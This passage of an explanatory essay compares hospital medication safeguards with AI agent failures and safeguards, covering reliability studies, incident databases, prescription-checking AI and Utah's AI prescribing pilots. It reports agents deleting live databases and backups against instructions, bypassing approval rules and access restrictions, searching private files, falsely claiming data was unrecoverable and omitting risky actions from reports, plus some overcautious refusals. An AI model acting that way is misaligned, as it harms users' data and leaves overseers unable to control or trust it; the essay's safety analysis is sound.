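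Vanderbilt chose another solution in November 2018, when it stopped letting staff find paralyzing drugs on the override screen by typing their names. Staff now have to type "PARA", which brings up only the four paralyzing drugs, each with "PARALYZING AGENT" in front of its name. This would have kept vecuronium out of Vaught's search results, and a team that needs such a drug can still get it within seconds. A nurse who does not know the code could lose time, so the hospital put signs on the cabinets. The design is sensible, but the argument for it is based on how the error happened, not on measured results.

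Some data support better-targeted alerts. In their review, Alruwaili and colleagues cite a study at several US hospitals in which warnings tailored to each patient's kidney function were associated with fewer inappropriate overrides than standard warnings. Counting inappropriate overrides is a closer measure of safety than counting all overrides, because it leaves out the warnings doctors were right to dismiss. They do not report whether fewer patients came to harm.

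## Whether the comparison holds for AI agents

The cabinet at Vanderbilt could do little more than open a drawer, and a nurse did the rest. An AI agent can take every step of a comparable task itself, such as finding a customer's booking, working out whether it qualifies for a refund and paying it. The hospital record's relevance to AI agents depends on whether they fail in the same ways as pharmacy machines.

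### What agents share with pharmacy machines

Pharmacy automation and AI agents both work quickly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the live database of the company PocketOS and its backups in about nine seconds. Another coding agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The Boston pharmacy took about three days to send out that many doses.

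Pharmacy automation and AI agents can also both repeat one mistake many times. An agent from Lovable, a company whose software builds apps, wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so it let in the people it should have kept out. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. Like the strong heparin in the Indianapolis cabinet, the faulty check was in place before anyone noticed it, and it exposed every app that used it in the same way.

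The PocketOS deletion was also a shared-cause failure. The agent used an access token, a digital key, that someone had issued for managing web domains but that also allowed it to delete live data and backups. A backup is a poor safeguard against deletion if the same token can delete both the backup and the live data, just as a bedside scan is a poor safeguard against a wrong drug if the pharmacy has put the wrong barcode on the packet.

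Finally, people come to trust a system that usually works. UCSF stopped having pharmacists check its robot's output, and Wang and colleagues warn that people who have to approve an agent's actions can end up doing so without much thought. They cite a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months and died when his car drove under a truck trailer. During the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds, despite 13 warnings. An office worker who has approved fifty routine requests from an agent could easily form the same habit, even though Autopilot steers a car instead of working through software tools.

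### Where the comparison breaks down

A dispensing robot has a short list of actions, and a barcode can confirm that it has picked the right drug for an order. An AI agent chooses its own steps, and often there is nothing to check them against. In one case that Wang's group collected, a user asked an agent to tidy a computer desktop and could not see which files it was removing. The agent removed a folder containing about 15 years of family photographs, and no scan could have confirmed whether that folder was clutter.

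An agent's task also has more steps where something can go wrong. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that an agent's errors can build up over a long sequence of steps with few human checks. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and nothing corrects the mistakes, a 50-step task has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. Real agents do better when they notice and fix a mistake, and worse when one mistake makes the next more likely.

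The two cases also differ in timing. Several people had a chance to stop the San Francisco overdose before the boy took it, but when an agent deletes a file or sends an email, the action usually takes effect at once. Unlike an injection, however, the deletion of a database can be undone if the company has a good backup.

The biggest advantage agents have over the robot is that they might catch absurd orders. Language models learn from text that contains a lot about normal doses, so an agent in the San Francisco robot's place might have questioned the order for 38½ tablets. But an agent might also change a correct order into a wrong one, which a robot that only packs what it receives would not do.

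### Measuring how often and how badly agents fail

Tests of AI agents usually report how many tasks the agent completes, which is even less informative about harm than a count of dispensing errors. An agent that misnames a folder and one that permanently deletes it have both failed one task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separate how often an agent breaks a rule from how serious the violation is.

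They set rules for each test, such as charging customers the correct amount and verifying a caller's identity. A language model then reads the record of each task and grades any violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0) in severity. If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the worst violation counts. The safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity in those tasks)

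The second factor plays the same role as the harmful share does for pharmacy errors. The table compares two imaginary agents.

| | Tasks with a violation | Average severity | Frequency × severity | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10% | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| Agent B | 2% | 1.0 | 0.020 | 0.980 |

Suppose that in 1,000 tasks, agent A commits 100 minor violations and agent B commits 20 grave ones. Agent B gets the better score although its failures are worse.

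This ranking depends on the weights. Agent B ranks above agent A only if a grave violation counts less than five times as much as a minor one, and on Rabanser's scale it counts four times as much. Someone who thought wiping a shared drive was a hundred times worse than misplacing a file would choose agent A. The scale also doesn't account for how many people a violation affects. Exposing one customer's records and exposing 45,000 customers' records have the same maximum score of 1.0.

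Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's overall reliability by averaging its scores for consistency, coping with changed conditions and predicting its own success. They leave safety out because grave failures are rare, and good results elsewhere would hide them. Instead, they treat any decline in safety as a separate problem that good performance cannot offset. This is sensible but doesn't go quite far enough. The safety score is itself an average, so an agent that does catastrophic harm in 1% of its tasks and behaves perfectly in the rest still scores 0.99.

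The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all of which now have successors. One test used general research tasks, and the other simulated an airline's customer service, where agents could change bookings and issue refunds.

The most capable recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. So on these tasks, the violations that remained at lower rates were not mainly grave, contrary to what the second view would predict. But the test is too small to show much about rare disasters. In the basic test, each agent attempted 26 customer service tasks five times each. Even if those 130 attempts were independent, an agent that committed no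 grave violations in the test could still commit them in up to 2.3% of attempts, by the rule of three. If repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same outcome, the limit is closer to one task in nine.

Other aspects of reliability improved less. A robot that receives the same order twice will normally pick the same drug both times. To test whether agents are as consistent, Rabanser's group squared the difference between an agent's success rate and its failure rate on each task, then averaged the results across tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four attempts out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. All the models scored low, and smaller ones were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Many also did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

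Recent models became better at estimating how likely they were to have succeeded. This could help a company decide which results a person should check, although the models' ability to tell successes from failures improved on only one of the two tests. The study used one software set-up per test. A language model can also misjudge severity, as can the doctors who graded pharmacy errors.

### How agents respond to ordinary errors

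Agents in normal use often find that a file is missing or a web page won't load. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) gave agents simple tasks and introduced problems like these, without trying to trick the agents. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.85%), the agent responded with at least one action that the study graded as medium or high in severity. For example, some agents searched through unrelated private files, got around access restrictions, contacted strangers or gave a misleading account of what they had done.

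The errors seem to have triggered this behavior. In 406 successful, error-free runs of the same kinds of task, the researchers found one medium-severity action and no high-severity ones.

The agent's behavior resembles a hospital workaround. Like a nurse with a damaged label, the agent is trying to finish the job, and it can leave an equally misleading record. The agents' final reports left out about half of the medium- and high-severity actions, so a user who read only the report would often have had no reason to look further.

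The 64.85% figure covers only runs that contained an error, so it does not mean that agents misbehave in most of their work. If one task in a hundred ran into such an error and agents reacted as they did in the study, about 0.65% of tasks would involve a medium- or high-severity action. The grades describe risk more than damage, like the Boston panel's judgments of what an error could have done. Some of the agents had wide access to the computer. The researchers consider this typical of how people use agents, but a cautious company might not allow it.

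The consequences could still extend well beyond the task. During one trial run, an agent that couldn't find a web page searched so widely that it picked up unrelated material, which led OpenAI to block the researchers' account. University administrators and campus security eventually became involved.

The researchers mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-5 but also ran other models, including newer ones. Of the 13 kinds of risky behavior they identified, five became steadily more common from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. This appears to conflict with Rabanser's finding that newer models break fewer rules. The difference may be because the customer service agents could usually finish their tasks by following the rules, whereas Jha's agents could no longer use the obvious route. A more capable model may need fewer improper shortcuts but be better at finding them when it is stuck. The evidence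 for this is limited because the researchers ran the other models far fewer times than GPT-5.

### Agent failures outside the laboratory

The best-known agent failure is probably from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database. The company's founder, Jason Lemkin, had repeatedly told the agent not to make any changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent replied afterwards that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier state. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data.

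The severity of this failure depended heavily on what happened after the deletion. If Lemkin had believed the agent, as the San Francisco nurse believed the barcode system, he might have given up on data he could have restored. The PocketOS agent made a similar mistake but also deleted the backups, which removed the usual means of recovery. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

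Another case resembles an override, though nobody decided to use one. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was using access inherited from an engineer to fix a bug. Two people normally had to approve changes to live systems, but the engineer's elevated access let the agent bypass that rule. It deleted and rebuilt part of the system, and a service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours.

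Wang's group found these cases among 695 incidents in two public databases. The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure and recorded whether a person took part in each step or the system led the task. A person took part in each step in 453 incidents, many of which involved ordinary chatbots and voice assistants. Only the other 242 involved systems close to what people usually mean by an AI agent.

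| Kind of failure | Person involved at each step (453 incidents) | System led the task (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| The system went beyond what the user had asked | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody noticed the error before it had effects | 114 | 38 |
| Someone could see the problem but had no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could properly repair the damage | 22 | 20 |

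The third row has the largest contrast. People saw a problem too late to stop it in 22% of the incidents where the system led the task, compared with 1% of the other incidents. This would be expected if autonomous systems often finish before anyone can react. But Wang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from such differences, because the databases contain only failures that became public, and a deleted company database makes the news more often than a wrong refund, which usually goes unreported. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble, so the collection can't provide a failure rate. The Dutch registry of medication incidents can't provide one either.

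The collection is also incomplete. The researchers checked a random sample of 280 incidents their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed roughly 230 in all. None of the 23 required a new category, which suggests the list of failure types is more reliable than the counts.

Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent's failures depend on both the underlying model and how much the agent does between human checks. This agrees with the third view, but it comes from comparing reports of different incidents. Jha's experiment shows more directly that the model is not the only factor, because it ran the same model, GPT-5, in four software set-ups that control how a model uses its tools. One set-up produced 94 of the 110 false or unsupported claims, and another produced 58% of the unrequested contacts with other people. The set-up clearly affected which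 failures occurred, although the study did not test whether closer human supervision would have reduced them.

### AI that writes directions and checks orders

AI already helps process prescriptions, usually with a person checking its work. At Amazon Pharmacy, a technician rewrites each doctor's directions as a plain instruction, such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily", and a pharmacist reviews it. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system that suggests the wording to the technician. A small language model picks out details such as the dose and frequency, and fixed rules assemble them into a sentence. If the frequency is missing, or a detail conflicts with a drug database, the system makes no suggestion.

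The researchers compared MEDIC with a language model trained on 1.5 million directions. Across 1,200 prescriptions, the other model made about 1.5 times as many errors as MEDIC. But on the roughly 80% of prescriptions where MEDIC offered a suggestion, the other model made only 0.58 times as many. MEDIC made fewer errors overall because it stopped on the hard cases without suggesting directions, while the other model produced directions for them with misleadingly high confidence.

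In the same study, a general-purpose model, a 2023 version of Claude, made 4.38 times as many errors as MEDIC and 5.87 times as many clinically severe ones. Its errors were therefore about a third more likely to be severe than MEDIC's, although there were so few severe errors that this could be chance. In one case it added an extra dose of insulin at bedtime, which could have killed the patient. Mohsen Bayati, one of MEDIC's developers, explains in Stanford's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* that training does little to penalize a language model for changing "weekly" to "daily". With methotrexate, that change can be fatal. The models in this comparison are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence of the value of fixed rules than of what current models can do.

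When Amazon used MEDIC in production, near misses involving medication directions fell by 33% compared with its previous system. Unlike the Kobe results, this figure covers only errors that pharmacists caught, so less careful checking could also explain the fall.

In more recent studies, AI looks for faults in a doctor's order. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tested this with 213 prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital. Experts had judged 62 of them inappropriate. Two junior pharmacists reviewed the prescriptions with and without help from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model that ran on the hospital's own server.

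| Reviewer | Faulty prescriptions missed (of 62) | Sound prescriptions flagged (of 151) |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 28 | 9 |
| AI alone | 0 | 15 |
| Pharmacist with AI | 1 | 5 |

The AI caught every fault, including all 11 inappropriate doses. Adding a pharmacist cut the false alarms by two-thirds but let one fault through. The pharmacists worked about twice as fast with the AI's help. Liu's group reports that in an earlier study, *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a person and a language model together found more medication errors than either did alone.

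Part of the success came from giving the AI each drug's official package insert, which the software looked up by the drug's code before each review. With this text, the AI made statements that contradicted either the insert or accepted medical guidance in 10 of the 213 prescriptions, down from 42 without it. The insert partly fills the role of a barcode, because it comes from outside the model and a pharmacist can check the AI's reasoning against it.

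The test provides weaker evidence about the most dangerous errors. In 51 of the 62 faulty prescriptions, the drug did not suit the recorded diagnosis. None of the 62 contained a clinically significant drug interaction or a drug that the patient's condition ruled out. *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety* partly fills that gap, reporting that GPT-5 identified 95% of the significant drug interactions in 40 invented cases involving anesthesia. Real cases can be harder because the important fact may be buried in a long record. In *RxEval* (2026), a test of how well 16 models recommend medicines, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes overlooked an allergy or a current drug that the record plainly stated. They also sometimes failed to infer from laboratory results that a patient's kidneys were impaired and that the prescription needed adjusting. These examples do not show how common such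 failures are.

Some hospitals already use AI checks in routine work. NUHS, a hospital group in Singapore, reports that its MedVerify tool automatically flagged an order for a patient prescribed both metoclopramide, an anti-nausea drug, and olanzapine, an antipsychotic (NUHS, 2026).

None of these systems had the freedom of a full agent. *Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge* (Demirhan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined a system that came closer, because it could request information from outside sources, such as drug labels, before answering questions about treatment. It answered about 70% of the questions correctly. Over 2,079 questions, it also made more than 342,000 failed requests, about 165 per question, because it left out a required detail, a mistake a person would probably have corrected after two rejections.

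The researchers also report that when a question appeared again, the agent chose a different answer letter in 154 of 155 cases. Simple inconsistency doesn't explain this, because random guessing among four options would have repeated the letter about 39 times, not once. The repeated questions may have listed the options in a different order, in which case a new letter could stand for the same answer.

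Given the results on order checking, a current model would plausibly have noticed the San Francisco overdose if asked to look for mistakes. An agent in the robot's position would instead have the job of filling the order. Jha's agents rarely did anything risky until an obstacle kept them from finishing a task, and a dose warning is that kind of obstacle. Tests of order checking cannot show whether an agent would stop because of the warning or try to get around it.

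## How to keep an AI agent's failures local

The people who deploy an agent can block huge doses with software that the agent cannot change, as hospitals do with a hard stop in their ordering systems. They then don't have to rely on the agent to heed a warning. Other pharmacy safeguards also have counterparts for agents, though the evidence for them is uneven.

| In the pharmacy | For an AI agent | Evidence on agents |
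|---|---|---|
| Small ward stocks | Narrow permissions and caps on spending | Small-scale test of permissions; caps rest on analogy |
| Single-dose packets | Small actions, each checked before it takes effect | Small-scale test of the checks; small steps rest on analogy |
| Hard stops | Limits enforced by software outside the model | Tested, mostly on a small scale |
| Recall of doses already sent | Logs and undo | Analogy, plus a few real incidents |
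| Independent double checks | Checks that use different data, not a second copy of the same model | Tests on language models rather than full agents |

### Limits outside the model

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested several of these limits on an agent that operates business software. They put a layer of ordinary code between the language model and the application. The layer offers the model only the actions that the current user has permission to take. If the model proposes an action with missing or invalid details, the layer rejects it before anything changes. If several records could match a request, the layer asks the user to choose. It can also hold sensitive actions until a person confirms them.

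In 25 trials covering seven kinds of failure, the agent with this layer completed 23 tasks and took no unsafe actions. The other two stopped without changing anything. With safety layers switched off, the agent completed 17. The layer's specific error messages helped the model correct its requests, whereas the unrestricted agent repeated failed requests or wrongly reported success. The result is encouraging but weak. The researchers were testing their own system, and if the trials were independent, chance would produce a gap of at least six tasks about one time in 14.

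Zero unsafe actions in 25 trials is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%. Sohail and Haider reply that some of their limits do not depend on statistics, because code that hides an action from the model hides it every time. This holds for the faults the code covers, if the code is correct. They also describe Agent-C, a system that makes agents take steps in a fixed order, such as confirming a user's identity before opening data. It made agents follow its rules in every case and also made them more useful.

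But a limit can't stop a mistake that looks valid. Even without the new layer, the application's own access rules stopped most violations in the trials. Two changes to the wrong record still went through, because the user had permission to make them and the details were in the correct format. A mislabelled packet passes a barcode scan for much the same reason. Catching this kind of mistake requires someone who knows which record the user meant.

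Narrow permissions limit the damage when a mistake gets through. If the PocketOS agent's access token had worked only for web domains, the agent could not have used it to delete the company's data. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer with restricted access to files and the network. A second layer outside the sandbox limits how many requests the agent can make and how much it can spend.

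Their work catalogs designs without testing them experimentally, so the case for spending caps depends on the analogy with small drug stocks. A cap can also fail the way those stocks did in the fatal phenytoin case, where the nurse collected vials from three machines. An agent with three accounts could likewise spend up to the limit on each, so the cap has to cover all the accounts together.

### Small steps and separate checks

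For an AI agent, the equivalent of a single-dose packet is an action that changes one record, with a check before the next action. Huang and Zhou describe a planner that divides a task into parts, each of which the system can reverse, but too many parts make the work slow and hard to coordinate. Small steps can also add up to a large mistake, as 38½ separate packets did in San Francisco. Software therefore has to check the running total as well as each step.

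A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for an independent check. Suppose a model misses 10% of errors. If two copies missed errors independently, only 1% would get past both. But if 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a blind spot that both copies share, a little over 8% will get past both. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reports a similar result from a mathematical model of large groups of agents, in which adding more agents built on the same language model does not dilute the risk from a fault in that model.

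Tests on language models give this argument some support. Huang and Zhou cite a 2024 paper by Jie Huang and colleagues, which found that language models cannot reliably correct themselves without outside feedback. They also cite CRITIC, a system in which models did better when they checked their work with tools than when they only reread it. But Self-Refine, in which a model revises its own drafts two to four times, improved results by about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. Self-review can therefore be useful, but if the source data contain a wrong dose, rereading them gives the model no new evidence.

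### Logs, undo and irreversible actions

To recall an agent's mistakes, a company needs a log of every record the agent changed, with the previous value and the data the agent relied on. The agent must not control this log, because Jha's agents often left risky actions out of their own reports. The Replit and PocketOS cases show why the company also needs a backup that the agent cannot delete.

Even with a log, someone still has to find the fault. Sohail and Haider cite AgentHallu, a test in which models had to find the step where an agent went wrong, based on 693 records of agents' work. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found it only 41.1% of the time, and accuracy was 11.6% for mistakes in using tools. Newer models may do better, but a company that plans to trace faults with AI should test it on deliberately planted faults.

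Undo is useless for actions that nobody can reverse. Nagaraj and Lee define the expected harm from an agent as

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

They call the last factor the "blast radius". They prove that only prevention, not detection or undo, can reduce irreversible harm. The proof assumes that a reviewer cannot intercept the action. This assumption holds if the review comes after a payment has irreversibly left the bank, but not if the agent must wait for approval before sending it.

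A company should therefore require approval before irreversible actions and can rely more on logs and undo for the rest. A delay can sometimes make an action reversible. Someone can still cancel an email that is held for ten minutes before it is sent, or a prescription that is waiting in a queue.

### A bound on reach

If each action affects one record, the number of records that a fault can reach is at most the smaller of these two figures:

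- actions per hour × hours until someone finds the fault and stops the agent
- the cap on actions between checks

If an agent handles 200 records an hour and someone finds a fault after four hours, the fault can affect 800 records. If the agent must stop after every 20 records until someone has checked them, the fault can affect only 20. This limit makes no difference for an agent that handles three records an hour, because it would handle only 12 in four hours.

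The limit of 20 holds only if the check finds the fault. If each check has the same chance, m, of missing it, and the cap is c, the average reach is

c ÷ (1 − m)

With a cap of 20, a fault affects 40 records on average if checks miss it half the time, and 100 if they miss it four times out of five. If the checks can never detect the fault, the agent continues until someone finds it another way, and the number of affected records goes back to 800.

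The cap also has to count records instead of commands, because one command can delete a whole database. If a company runs 50 copies of an agent, each with its own cap of 20, a shared fault can affect 1,000 records before the first checks. A single cap for all the copies would keep the total at 20, but most copies would spend much of their time waiting.

### A repeat prescription with the wrong unit

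In this invented example, a group of clinics uses an agent to renew prescriptions. The agent reads each patient's current prescription, confirms that a renewal is due, writes a new one and sends it to a pharmacy. It is working through a backlog of renewals for one liquid medicine at 200 an hour.

The medicine contains 2 mg per milliliter. Overnight, a software update changed the unit for its doses in the clinics' records from milligrams to milliliters. A patient who should take 5 mg, which is 2.5 ml, now has a recorded dose of 5 ml, which contains 10 mg. The fault doubles every dose, and with a liquid five times as concentrated, it would have made every dose ten times too large.

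Narrow permissions don't help here. The agent may renew a prescription only if the drug and dose stay the same, and according to its data they do. A second copy of the model would read the same record and probably approve the renewal too. A dose of 10 mg doesn't look odd either, because some patients are correctly prescribed that much.

A dose limit catches some of the errors. Suppose the highest safe dose is 20 mg and software outside the model rejects anything larger. The first seven patients normally take 10 mg or less, so their doubled doses are within the limit. The eighth normally takes 12 mg, which the fault doubles to 24 mg, so the software blocks the renewal.

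If the agent moves on to the ninth patient after the eighth patient's dose is refused for exceeding the limit, it will keep writing doubled doses. If it reduces the eighth dose to 20 mg to get past the limit, the patient still receives too much and the evidence of the fault disappears. The refusal should therefore pause the whole batch, and the agent should not be able to change the dose or restart itself.

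Comparing each new prescription with the pharmacy's record of the last supply would reveal the fault at the first patient. The record lists 2.5 ml, while the new prescription is for 5 ml, and the faulty update did not change the pharmacy's data. This check would also stop some correct renewals, because doctors sometimes change a dose between supplies. A person would have to approve those.

The table assumes that a pharmacist who checks a batch of 20 notices the wrong unit.

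| Safeguards | Wrong renewals written | Wrong renewals sent to a pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| None; someone finds the fault after four hours | 800 | 800 |
| Cap of 20, with renewals sent at once | 20 | 20 |
| Cap of 20, with renewals held until the check | 20 | 0 |
| Cap, hold and a dose limit that pauses the batch | 7 | 0 |
| All of these and a comparison with the last supply | 0 | 0 |

With the dose limit, staff can use the log to find and cancel the seven wrong renewals before any patient is affected. They then correct the unit, search for other prescriptions that the update changed, and restart the agent with a small batch. Without the limit, they would have to telephone pharmacies and patients, and any patient who had already taken a double dose might need monitoring.

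### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has allowed an AI service called Doctronic to renew prescriptions since January 2026. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the service covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that the AI may not handle controlled drugs, start a new prescription or change a treatment. It must pass a case to a physician if the information conflicts or the case is complex. The state can change or cancel the pilot.

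Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of drugs before a prescription goes out and the next 1,000 afterward. It also reports that Jaiswal and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, found no public evidence that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. They warned that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Likewise, a wrong unit counts as conflicting information only if the system has a second record to compare it with.

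Tracing patients could also be harder than in the example. Jaiswal's group reports that the state's agreement frees Doctronic from the usual duty to keep and provide each patient's medical record. A recall would therefore depend on the company's own logs, which may be good.

Doctronic has reported 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the first physician to review a renewal agreed with the AI 91% of the time. The figure rises to 97% if approval by either the first or a second physician counts as agreement. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review.

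From January to September, the service received 2,317 requests. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. Nonalgorithmic does not give the number reviewed, but the rate would be at least 0.56%, which assumes physicians reviewed every request. These 13 cases are closer to potential adverse drug events than to injuries.

A second pilot lets an AI write first prescriptions, though only for mild to moderate acne. Nolla Health started it on October 5, 2026. Adults answer questions and photograph their faces, and the AI chooses from a short list of topical treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that clinicians handle anything else.

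ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly. In the third stage, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a clinician. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

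If 500 cases passed without a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one patient in 167, by the rule of three. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 500 on average would have about a 37% chance of seriously harming no one in 500 cases. KSL describes the second stage as the *next* 500 or so patients, which would bring the total to about 600 and lower the limit to 0.5%.

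Even 0.6% may be too low for the AI working alone. In the first 100 cases, physicians could correct a dangerous prescription before the patient used it, so the lack of injuries is weak evidence of how the AI would have done without them. Only the other 400 cases directly test the AI alone, and 400 cases without an injury are consistent with a rate of up to 0.75%. Nolla also tested its system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but KSL does not report the results.

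The short drug list probably does more than the reviews to limit severity. A poor choice of acne cream can irritate the skin, while a dosing mistake with methotrexate can kill. Clean results from this pilot would therefore not justify using the same review schedule for more dangerous drugs. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) requires every party to sign any change to the approved plan, which makes it hard to widen the pilot quietly. It also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service, so the company has a financial reason to keep failures small.

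The longer the gap between reviews, the more patients a repeated fault can affect. The second stage lasts at least eight weeks and has weekly reviews. If 400 patients joined at an even rate over eight weeks, a fault could affect about 50 of them between reviews. At the same pace, about 200 patients would receive prescriptions between the monthly reviews of the third stage. If a fault affected one in ten of them, a random 10% sample would have about a 12% chance of missing all 20. Patients also have weekly check-ins, which may reveal a fault sooner if it causes symptoms they notice.

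### What the limits cost

A person often checks work more slowly than an agent produces it. At the Kobe pharmacists' median of 23 seconds a prescription, checking a batch of 20 would take nearly eight minutes, but an agent handling 200 an hour produces a new batch every six minutes. One pharmacist working without a break could check only about 157 prescriptions an hour, so the agent would have to slow down or the clinics would need more staff.

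The pressure to keep up encourages approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. Huang and Zhou suggest sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether someone can reverse them. Software would always block the most dangerous actions and allow the safest ones, and a person would decide on the rest. If only 5% of an agent's 200 hourly actions went to a person, that person would have six minutes for each. This sorting can miss faulty actions that look routine. Software could approve all the doubled doses in the repeat-prescription example, so automatically approved actions still need a check against other data.

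Strict limits also make an agent less useful. In Doctronic's first five months, the AI declined to renew 28% of requests, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals too cautious, so about one request in 12 went to a physician unnecessarily. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more, but looser rules may let through more renewals that a physician would have stopped. Some refusals cause no loss. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), the reporter was denied a normally eligible refill and sent to a doctor, then declined the drug because of a recent refill.

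Some limits slow an agent only modestly. In Sohail and Haider's trials, the agent with every safeguard was still 13.5 times as fast as a person working manually, and the two versions of the agent ranged from 13 to 18 times as fast. The safeguards therefore slowed the agent by at most about a quarter, and it completed more tasks with them. This may not hold for less predictable work. A company can list the valid ways to change a customer record, but it is much harder to list everything an agent might need to do to investigate an unfamiliar software fault.

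Staff need a way around the limits in an emergency. If the prescription agent has paused on a Saturday night and a patient with asthma has run out of medicine, waiting until Monday could be more dangerous than skipping the check. A pharmacist or doctor should be able to supply that one patient while the agent remains paused. Restarting the agent to clear the whole queue would also help that patient, but it would expose everyone else to the fault. Amazon's Kiro incident shows the danger of such broad exceptions.

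Like an override on a ward cabinet, an override for an agent should cover one action, require a reason and expire afterward. This suits a single patient better than a failure across many computers. An agent repairing hundreds of crashed servers could prolong the outage if it had to stop after every 20. Staff could let it repair a few first, confirm that those servers work, and then raise the limit for that repair only.
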